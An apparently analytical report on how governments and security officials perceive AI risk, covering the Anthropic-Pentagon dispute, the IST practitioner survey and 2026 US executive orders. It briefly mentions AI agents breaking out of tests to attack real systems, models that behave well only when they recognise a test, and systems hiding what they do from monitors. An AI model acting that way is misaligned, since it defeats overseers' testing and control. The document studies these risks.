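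The Soviet government publicised the theory of nuclear winter abroad, where it helped the campaign against new American missiles. American intelligence analysts concluded at the time that Moscow was interested mainly in propaganda. But some Soviet scientists had unusually good access to the leadership. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov advised Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to act. Gorbachev was retired by then, and his account of his motives flatters him. He also had a weak economy to rescue and had lived through the Chernobyl accident, so it is hard to tell how much the models influenced him.

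The historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest account of the nuclear winter episode in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found that it had little direct effect on American nuclear policy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made a stronger case for scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), but mainly over Soviet decisions on other matters, such as Gorbachev's suspension of nuclear tests. The nuclear winter episode is therefore reasonable evidence that outsiders can make officials acknowledge a danger, but much weaker evidence that acknowledging it changes what officials do.

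### Sears on humanity and the nation

In his dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a general explanation for why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action to protect humankind. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract.

Sears thought that great powers choose between two ways of framing a dangerous technology. In "humanity securitization", the technology threatens everyone, and governments should restrain it together. This framing can lead to agreement between great powers. In "national securitization", the threat is that a rival will get the technology, and the remedy is to stay ahead. When this framing prevails, governments fear the other state more than the technology, and they treat a danger to humanity as a danger to the nation.

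In Sears's theory, three conditions determine which story prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the power and interests of the people who press each story at home, and leaders' own beliefs. These overlap with the explanations based on rivalry, outside persuasion and leaders, so support for the theory would not show that persuasion matters most.

Sears studied the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014. Nuclear winter was not one of his cases, although it seems to fit.

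The atomic case supports him well. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, hoping to avoid an arms race. Instead, they treated Bohr as a security risk and agreed to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Two years later the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One attributes the plan's failure to factors including Cold War tensions, secrecy and worries about sovereignty, and another concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

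The biological case is closer to a success. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and the great powers agreed on a ban three years later. But the Soviet Union then secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme, so fear of the other side, or at least a wish for an advantage, continued despite the agreement.

Sears could say much less about AI. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended the dissertation in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and died in a fire the following March. He did not live to see the Bletchley summit or the American debate about a race to superintelligence. His writing on AI is best read as an early forecast from a theory based on only two finished cases, though the forecast has held up fairly well.

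Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation for these failures. They found existing explanations unconvincing for nuclear weapons and climate change, and looked instead at how people think about time. To accept that humanity is in mortal danger, an audience has to believe that humanity's time could run out. If that is the obstacle, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not remove it.

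### How the warning about AI changed on its way to Washington

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and a few prominent Chinese researchers. The statement described a danger to humanity and did not identify an enemy.

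Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to a Senate committee. He called machines that act on their own a longer-term risk, but put more weight on biological attacks, which he thought AI might enable many more people to carry out within two or three years. He also asked the government to secure the supply of advanced chips, partly to preserve the American lead. His emphasis on biological attacks was defensible, since that danger seemed nearer and easier to test. It was also the part of his message that intelligence analysts already knew how to handle, because it involved a human attacker.

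It is hard to say who is outside the establishment, because some of the people who carried the message had been officials themselves. Jason Matheny ran the American intelligence agencies' research arm before he founded CSET. He later worked in the Biden White House, and took over RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives large sums for work on AI risk, funded both CSET and AI research at RAND. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order. In 2024, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board.

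By March 2025 the frame had changed a great deal. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre that had organised the extinction statement, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the congressional AI commission, and Alexandr Wang, whose company supplied the Pentagon. Hatz describes the paper as adapting the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Each great power would be able to attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, which might deter both from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposed strengthening American competitiveness and keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors". It still included the fear of losing control of AI, but most of its remedies resembled Cold War nuclear strategy.

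Hatz thinks nuclear comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because they provide precise language and examples of what not to do. But that language was made for two hostile states, so an official who uses it to think about AI will naturally look for a rival state.

Commercial interest is another possible reason for the change. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and by July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company that sells to the armed forces has an obvious reason to talk about Chinese AI and a less obvious one to warn that its product might cause human extinction, though some critics regard that warning as a boast about the product's power. The public record can't show how much of the change came from sincere concern about China, how much from sales, and how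 much from learning what officials would listen to.

### Whether the word "safety" has lowered standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have damaged military safety by changing what "safety" means. In engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't harm people, the environment or important assets when used for a particular purpose. In AI, "safety" has come to mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities. Khlaaf and Myers West call this change "safety revisionism".

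They contrast it with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the atomic bomb and later worked on nuclear power. Starr thought a society should first decide how much risk it will accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Technologists would estimate the dangers, but in a democracy they would not set the limit.

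Engineers can then write a "safety case", a structured argument that a specific system meets a limit of this kind in a specific setting. Under the strictest grade that Khlaaf and Myers West cite, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have borrowed the term, but in their frameworks they claim, for example, that a model will not try to undermine its safeguards or cause a catastrophe. The frameworks don't specify what probability of catastrophe would be too high, or exactly what would count as one.

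Khlaaf and Myers West fear that a Pentagon official who reads the term "safety case" will assume a product has passed tests that nobody has run, and will approve it for choosing targets or analysing intelligence. The supposed race with China gives the official a reason to hurry. They add that aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific requirements and would not accept a general test of vehicles, whereas AI companies offer general tests of general-purpose models.

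The engineering part of this critique is strong. Hegseth's strategy, issued less than a year later, set up a monthly board that can waive safeguards, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West feared. Their account of the cause is weaker. Hegseth told commanders to accept imperfect alignment, which lowers the standard more openly than using the vocabulary of AI safety to make a risky system look safe. Their critique also treats warnings about existential risk as part of the case for rapid adoption, but many people who give those warnings want adoption to slow down. Khlaaf and Myers West call claims about AI autonomy speculative, but they wrote before much of the present evidence about AI agents existed. An ordinary failure rate would also be misleading for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

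Defenders of the national security frame often reply to critics that officials act only on dangers put in their own terms. The arms controllers of the 1960s are good evidence for this. They talked about protecting retaliatory forces, which strategists cared about, and scientists who would have preferred disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. Biden's 2024 memorandum also fits, since it gave agencies deadlines for testing AI for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber dangers.

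But the same memorandum gave loss of control no programme of its own. It included the parts of the warning that resembled familiar threats and left out most of the unfamiliar part. Using an agency's own terms may not be enough either. Harold Brode's team found a way to express fire damage in the nuclear planners' number system, but the planners' deputy director cancelled the research anyway. The reply is probably right that officials need a danger they can recognise, but the danger they come to recognise may differ from the one in the original warning.

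### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the American military's use of its model, Claude: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Hegseth had ordered officials in January to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which left those officials little room to compromise.

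The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. When Anthropic did not, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to opponents such as China. The administration accused the company of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

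Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed with each other. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation. DW reported that she thought the government was free to stop using Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges nonetheless thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In late August, Anthropic won again in the lower court. Axios reported at the time that the government would probably appeal and that the Washington case was still open. After the ruling, Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quoted Emil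 Michael, the undersecretary of war, as saying that the company was still a designated risk.

In the terms of securitisation theory, the Pentagon was the actor claiming a threat. It presented Anthropic, an American supplier, as a danger to national security and took an exceptional measure against it, and the judges were one of the audiences it had to convince. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly about what might happen if a machine chose its own targets, but the Pentagon treated it as a question of who gives orders to the armed forces. A disobedient company could be put on a list of adversaries in a way that an unreliable machine could not.

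The Pentagon had a reasonable argument, whatever one thinks of the label. No air force would let an aircraft manufacturer decide which missions to fly, and a supplier that can restrict its product during a war is a weakness. An officer might share Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons and still think Congress or the Pentagon should decide. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous American officers think AI is. It also offers little evidence about loss of control in the larger sense, since neither of Anthropic's limits addressed it.

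The Anthropic case is better evidence about the power of outsiders. The armed forces were already using the company's product, which gave it a position Sagan never had. Anthropic still didn't win an exception, partly because two competitors had agreed to the terms it refused.

### Similar visitors, different receptions

Worried experts and company heads had access to several governments in 2023. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the White House three weeks before they went to Downing Street. In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video to a conference in Beijing and asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. In July Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who had signed the extinction statement, briefed the UN Security Council at the same meeting as one of Anthropic's founders. Arguments about catastrophic AI risk could also reach governments through unofficial talks between American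 and Chinese experts.

Britain and the United States at first responded alike, each announcing an AI safety institute in the first days of November 2023. Their policies diverged after Trump returned to office, when different outsiders were advising the president. His AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who thought fears of catastrophe were exaggerated. Outsiders may still have shaped American policy, but their influence explains much less if a leader can find outsiders to support almost any frame. We would also need to know why the leader listens to one and not another.

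Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in a 1994 article on the end of the Cold War that the effect of outside ideas depends on how a state is organised. Many people can get a hearing in Washington, but they need a broad coalition to change policy, and a new government can undo their work. Soviet leaders were much harder to reach, but once Gorbachev was convinced, he could change policy quickly. The argument fits Biden's order, which was soon revoked, quite well. For China, it suggests that a few scientists with access to top leaders matter more than conferences do. Andrew Yao, a celebrated computer scientist who has joined international warnings about AI, received a personal letter from Xi in 2024. Outsiders don't know whether the two have ever discussed the risk of losing control of AI.

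Haas suggested comparing countries where an expert community is active with countries where it isn't. Russia comes closest to the second kind. Soviet climate modellers worked with Americans in 1983, but after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 many Russian AI researchers emigrated, and leading Western laboratories had little contact with those who stayed. Russian officials have said almost nothing in public about AI escaping human control, as one would expect if security establishments learn of the danger from outside experts. Rivalry explains this silence less easily, because a country so far behind in AI has a motive to raise the alarm and ask for rules that would slow the leaders. But Russian officials can read the published research themselves, and they may prefer to keep quiet because the rules could also restrict their own weapons.

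## Whether officials privately believe what their institutions say

Neither Gabbard's Senate testimony nor Hegseth's January strategy shows what their subordinates think. All five explanations are meant to account for how officials see the danger, but most of the evidence so far comes from what their institutions publish.

An institution's official frame, as stated in its documents, can differ from the beliefs its members share in confidence, even when no one is lying. Because several agencies have to approve a joint assessment, its drafters tend to cut any sentence that one agency won't accept. A minister's strategy is a set of orders, and staff can follow orders they think are unwise. By the end of 1965, Robert McNamara privately doubted that American forces could win in Vietnam, but he kept defending the war in public for two more years.

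### The American survey

The best evidence on AI comes from a confidential survey of American practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) starts from Jervis's point that governments act on what they perceive, and applies it to what officials think AI can do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the work.

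The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and earlier participants. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, which had more than 70 questions and took most of an hour. The researchers offered each of them $150 and promised to publish only combined results and unattributed quotations.

All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for its government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in an intelligence agency, some in more than one. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who helped write the report, said at its launch that her institute had found such people very hard to reach, according to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and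 Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

This group is close to the national security elite but not identical to it. About 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% gave technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 16% for intelligence. An ordinary CIA analyst or infantry colonel would probably have neither the AI experience nor the technology expertise.

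The published results also combine serving officials with former ones, who have less reason to be careful about what they say. General Lee Butler commanded American strategic nuclear forces until 1994, and two years after retiring he publicly called for abolishing nuclear weapons. A survey of retired commanders at that time might have been a poor guide to what their successors thought.

### Loss of control without catastrophe

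The respondents worried most about misuse, as American security officials usually have. When the researchers asked for the top three threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems and weaknesses in the security of those systems each received 39%.

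Ceding agency is a less conspicuous danger than rogue agents attacking Los Angeles. In their comments, some respondents described people slowly handing work over to AI until nobody fully understood what they had handed over or still had the skills to take it back.

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, but a quarter of respondents gave 15% or less and another quarter gave 75% or more. People with fairly similar careers therefore disagreed about whether this was likely or unlikely, and the median doesn't represent a view that most of them held.

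The Institute for Security and Technology was careless with this result when it publicised the survey. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that 33% of respondents expected the event, but 33% was the median estimate of its probability. At the launch, the lead author said that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although half of them had put the chance at 33% or lower.

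Respondents gave much lower estimates for catastrophe. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next 50 years below 1%.

Many respondents therefore seem to expect AI to escape human control without killing millions of people. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 33% and the chance of catastrophe at 3% must think that at most about one loss of control in eleven would lead to catastrophe. The implied share is lower still, because the catastrophe estimate also covers misuse and many more years.

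That could be a considered opinion, since an AI system might escape control and do limited damage, or people might recover control in time. But the respondents may also have understood the question differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The IST report describes the question simply as AI operating "outside human control", while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain it. A respondent thinking of an agent that ignores its limits for an afternoon could reasonably give a high number.

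The answer format may also have affected the results. Respondents could enter any percentage for loss of control, but they chose from a list of ranges for catastrophe. People asked to estimate the probability of something unfamiliar often give a round number such as 50%, and they may take a list with several small ranges as a sign that small answers are normal. The published results don't show how much of the difference this explains.

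### The 61% who found the risk too high

IST's most quoted finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. The researchers asked how likely a catastrophe was and, separately, how much risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. They then compared the two answers, rather than asking respondents directly whether the risk was too high.

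On acceptable risk, 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% said they were too uncertain to set a limit. Only 56 people gave definite answers on both estimated and acceptable risk. Of these, about 25 chose a higher range for their estimate than for their limit, nine chose the same range, and 22 chose a lower one. The 34 people in the first two groups are the 61%, but they are less than a third of everyone who took the survey.

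The nine are hard to classify because someone who chose the range from 1% to just under 5% for both answers might believe the risk is 1.5% and be willing to accept 4%. The share of people who clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit is 45%. One heading in the report's appendix, which reads that "most experts" put the risk above their limit, is therefore wrong.

Even the 25 did not necessarily oppose racing. Their estimates covered a catastrophe caused by AI from any country, whereas their limits were on the risk they would accept in pursuing AI leadership. An official might think the total risk is intolerable, expect China to create most of it, and conclude that the United States should move faster. The 61% is fair evidence of alarm about AI, but much weaker evidence of opposition to American policy.

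### Where the answers differ from American policy

The table compares the survey with what American officials had said in public by the end of March 2026.

| Subject | Official position | Confidential answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Humans decide | 96% agreed |
| Misuse | The threat assessment says little about it; Hegseth's strategy omits it | 72% ranked it among the top three threats |
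| Loss of control | Gabbard: humans must stay in control. Hegseth: accept the risks of imperfect alignment | Median chance of 33% within ten years, with wide disagreement |
| Speed and safety | Hegseth: moving too slowly is the greater danger | 29% favoured speed, 38% a balance and 32% safety |
| Bureaucracy | Hegseth: remove obstacles | About a quarter of comments on what holds the military back blamed slow procurement |

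The two columns do not generally conflict. Almost all respondents agreed with official policy on nuclear launch, and many shared Hegseth's impatience with the bureaucracy. One complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control", a phrase that could have come from the January strategy.

IST's chief executive and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in the report's foreword that respondents leaned towards caution over speed. The difference between 32% and 29% is about three people. The stronger answers are better evidence for their claim, since 12% wanted to strongly prioritise safety and only 2% speed. But the question was about AI development in general, so a respondent could want companies to slow down and still want the army to buy their existing products faster.

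The respondents probably differed more from Hegseth over testing. About 74% rated model testing and evaluation as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, more than for any other measure, and many complained in their comments that the government can't check companies' claims independently. Hegseth had told officials to remove obstacles in testing and certification. Someone could support both positions if existing tests are both slow and poor, but a board that can waive requirements doesn't give the government better tests.

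The survey also bears on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Among respondents, 56% supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation, and 52% would prohibit the use of AI in mass surveillance. These are close to the two limits the company had tried to keep, so its concerns were not unusual among practitioners, though the majorities are slim. The answers don't show whether respondents thought a supplier should impose such limits.

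IST claimed in a press release that its respondents agreed anonymously that mandatory regulation was necessary, but that this had not led to broad public calls for it. The claim appears to rest on the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions. Of these, 93% favoured some kind of standard for AI cyber risks, but they disagreed on which kind, and only 26% preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. This is too little evidence to show that national security officials in general privately want strict AI laws.

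When members of a large organisation disagree, it can't publish a document that represents all of them. If the respondents were typical of the Pentagon, about a third of its staff would disagree with a strategy that favoured speed, and nearly as many would disagree with one that favoured safety. Hegseth's strategy may therefore differ from what many of his subordinates think without contradicting any view they all share.

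### Who chose to answer

Fewer than a third of the people invited completed the survey, and they may have been more worried than the rest. The project's public page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, mentions a catastrophic loss of control and compares the work to Arthur Compton's wartime estimate of the danger of a catastrophic nuclear accident. Officials who regard such talk as science fiction would have had little reason to spend an hour on the survey.

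About 29 of the 111 respondents, or 26%, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If none of the other 239 people invited would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be about 8%. That assumption is extreme, but the published results can't rule it out.

There is some evidence for this kind of bias among technical experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. In the IST survey, 85% of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities, so colleagues who work on other things may well worry less. It isn't clear whether learning about the subject makes people worry or whether worried people choose to learn about it.

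Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. They also acknowledge that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top, and that 16 people answered in an interview, where they may have wanted to sound responsible. The foreword describes the sample's size as a protection against bias, but a larger group recruited through the same networks would probably lean the same way.

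The funder, the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. Its views are another reason for caution, although nothing suggests that it altered the results. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with the questions and analysis, and the report includes results that don't suit a campaign against AI, such as the low estimates of extinction risk.

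The survey closed before the public learned of the July incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real systems. The answers can't show how practitioners reacted to them, but they can serve as a baseline for later surveys.

### The missing surveys

No comparable confidential survey of Chinese, British or Russian security officials appears to be public. Researchers have asked British and Finnish officers whether they trust military AI, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed the general public in nine countries, including China and Russia, partly because elites would have been hard to survey. It argued that the public is often a good proxy for the elite. That may be reasonable for the study's task of recognising aircraft, but it is a poor assumption about people who read secret intelligence.

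The closest Chinese evidence comes from students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which educate many of China's future leaders. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 of them in April 2024. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI last among the listed possible causes of extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked it last in a similar poll.

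If Chinese officials think like these students, the gap in China might run the opposite way, with government documents expressing more alarm than officials feel. TC260's framework, with its warning about power-seeking AI, came out five months after the survey. But students are not officials, and opinions may have changed a good deal since 2024. Corvino and Li also warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think are safe. The survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid.

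Other Chinese evidence is even less direct. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports from personal experience that many Chinese and American experts have similar concerns. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes Chinese policy elites who have warned of hype about language models. Both views are plausible, but both come from public statements, in which Chinese experts have to consider who is reading.

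In Britain, politicians have been more open than officials. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 members of Parliament and the House of Lords had signed a statement by May 2026 that describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The campaign group ControlAI had asked them to sign it. A public signature may reflect a sincere fear, a wish to please voters or a good briefing, and most signatories do not help write threat assessments.

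Two surveys of other experts give some idea of whether the IST respondents were unusual. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. These results sound far more pessimistic than IST's partly because the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a threshold that a very expensive cyber attack could meet. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) reports that only 5% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Low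 confidence in government is evidently not limited to IST's contacts, although neither survey asked officials whether they agree with their own institutions.

### What a gap would mean for the five explanations

If a better survey confirmed that many American officials are more worried about AI than their institutions' documents suggest, the finding would fit poorly with strategic culture theory, which expects members of a security community to share basic beliefs and express them in policy. The spread of answers on loss of control already fits poorly with the claim that Americans have a common view of AI. A supporter of the theory could reply that the shared belief is more basic, perhaps that AI leadership is worth having. Johnston would look for this kind of assumption, but IST apparently did not ask about it, although it did ask how much risk people would accept for the sake of leadership.

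A gap would also suggest that socialisation had changed what officials say more than what they think. Socialisation could still explain the private beliefs if, for example, diplomats and soldiers had learned different ones. IST has invited other researchers to analyse its data, so someone could compare respondents from the State and Defense departments. But only about 35 respondents are from State and 45 from Defense, with some overlap, so a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

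Rivalry is the explanation most compatible with a gap between what officials believe and what their institutions say, since a government may race because it fears its rival, whatever its officials think of the technology. But a gap would count against the idea that rivalry works through motivated reasoning. If officials in a racing country talk themselves into believing that AI is safe, they should give low estimates of the risk even in confidence. Many of these respondents did not, although former officials have less reason to persuade themselves because they no longer have orders to justify.

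If leaders and agencies set the official frame, we would expect it to differ from what staff privately believe whenever a leader disagrees with them. Hegseth could issue his strategy without his staff's agreement. To support this explanation properly, researchers would need to show that the official frame changed with the president while private beliefs stayed much the same. They can't show this because nobody ran this survey under Biden.

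If outside persuasion is the explanation, a gap between officials' private beliefs and their institutions' statements would mean that experts had convinced individuals without changing the institutions, much as happened with nuclear winter. Publishing the survey may itself be a form of persuasion. A Future of Life Institute official called it a wake-up call for policymakers, and ControlAI writes in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that its campaign aims to build "common knowledge" of the risk. The hope is that privately worried people will speak up once they know others are worried too.

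The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that when people hide an opinion because they think few others hold it, their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is. A view that hardly anyone believes can then survive for years and collapse within weeks once a few people speak out. Something like this could be happening in Washington. In their written comments, IST's respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is progressing. They may not be representative of that community, or many of their colleagues may think the same and assume that they are alone. A future survey could help to separate these possibilities by asking officials to estimate the danger themselves and to guess what their colleagues would say.

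## What the events of 2026 changed

In June 2026 the US government made an AI company cut off access to its two most powerful models. In July a group of AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. In November the US Treasury Secretary announced that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in every major military decision that uses AI. The confidential survey of American practitioners closed too early to record any reaction to the break-in, so the best available evidence of reactions is what governments did after each event.

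### What would count as a changed belief

The political scientist Joseph Nye studied how American and Soviet officials changed their thinking about nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), he distinguished simple learning from complex learning. In simple learning, a government uses new information to find a better means to the same end. In complex learning, it recognises that its goals conflict and sets new priorities.

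In *Learning and Foreign Policy* (1994), Jack Levy defined learning as a change in people's beliefs, or in their confidence in those beliefs, that results from observing and interpreting experience. By this definition, people can learn something false. Levy also warned that policy can change without anyone learning anything. New officials may replace old ones, or a politician may cite the lessons of an event to justify what he already wanted to do.

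For AI, the beliefs that matter are about how bad the danger is and what causes it. Suppose a ministry learns that criminals are using AI to find software flaws, and orders its staff to repair flaws faster. It has changed its tactics, but it still thinks the attacker is a person. If it concludes that a program might start an attack nobody ordered, it has changed its belief about the cause, even if it orders the same repairs.

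Outsiders can't observe beliefs directly, but they can look for signs of them. Speeches are a weak sign because they cost so little. Better ones include:

- a new category in the annual threat assessment, with its own warning signs
- legal authority to inspect or stop an AI system
- money and staff for the problem in the budget
- regular exercises in which officials have to deal with a system that nobody controls

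Each of these can mislead, since agencies also ask for money when a subject is fashionable. The target of a new power also matters, because a power to keep foreigners away from a model implies a different danger from a power to stop the model itself.

### Claude Mythos and the order of 2 June

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic revealed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding flaws in computer code. Attackers could use it to break into sensitive systems. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), the company and the administration first tried to restrict access. AI experts quickly realized that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them soon.

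Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to call "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies would find and fix software flaws together.

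Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines before they are sold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the shelved May draft and the signed order rule this out. The drafters had also shortened the period of government access. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

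The order is fairly good evidence that officials had become more worried about AI-enabled hacking. The administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI developers, but the order created a new category of dangerous model and gave the NSA the authority to define it. It doesn't suggest, though, that officials had changed their view of who causes the harm. Trump told the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. He gave no instructions about a system that does so unprompted, or about biological weapons. The NSA's category also depends only on cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that was skilled at deceiving its testers but mediocre at hacking.

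### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Close readers disagreed about its direction. Klare saw a more cautious stance, because Trump called for rigorous testing and banned unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasised speed and protection against foreign theft.

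These readings differ partly because they make comparisons with different earlier policies. Hegseth had told officials in January to remove obstacles in testing, and the June memorandum calls for more care than that. Biden had ordered specific tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and Trump's replacement for that order mentions none of these.

In the memorandum, Trump did require that all AI systems that security agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he told agencies to prioritise research on making them so. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, and very different from Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment". Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an officer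 could do with a good log and an off switch, provided the system didn't hide what it was doing.

The definition of "AI incident response" is narrower, covering only degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether from malfunctions or attacks. Under this definition, it would be hard to report an agent that worked very well but did something nobody asked it to do.

Trump also wanted control over suppliers. In the same passage where he asked for controllable systems, he told agencies to make sure no company could disable or alter a system American forces depend on. That concern came from the dispute with Anthropic over military use of its model. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the memorandum's main purpose was to redefine the relationship between the government and AI companies, not just to spread the technology. The memorandum's text supports that conclusion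 reasonably well, though the analysis is academic and doesn't represent the Chinese government.

Klare attributes the new caution partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their restrictions. That may be right, but neither document mentions such behaviour, and the one person he quotes on the point leads an advocacy group. His other two causes, Mythos and the quarrel with Anthropic, correspond to provisions in the documents.

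Some of the better signs of revision would come later, if at all. Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive on autonomous weapons. Intelligence and defence officials had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. A test range for AI in national security depended on money from Congress. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting information about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, which means watching rivals. He did not give the intelligence agencies a similar instruction to watch for AI systems that escape human control.

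### Keeping foreigners away from a model

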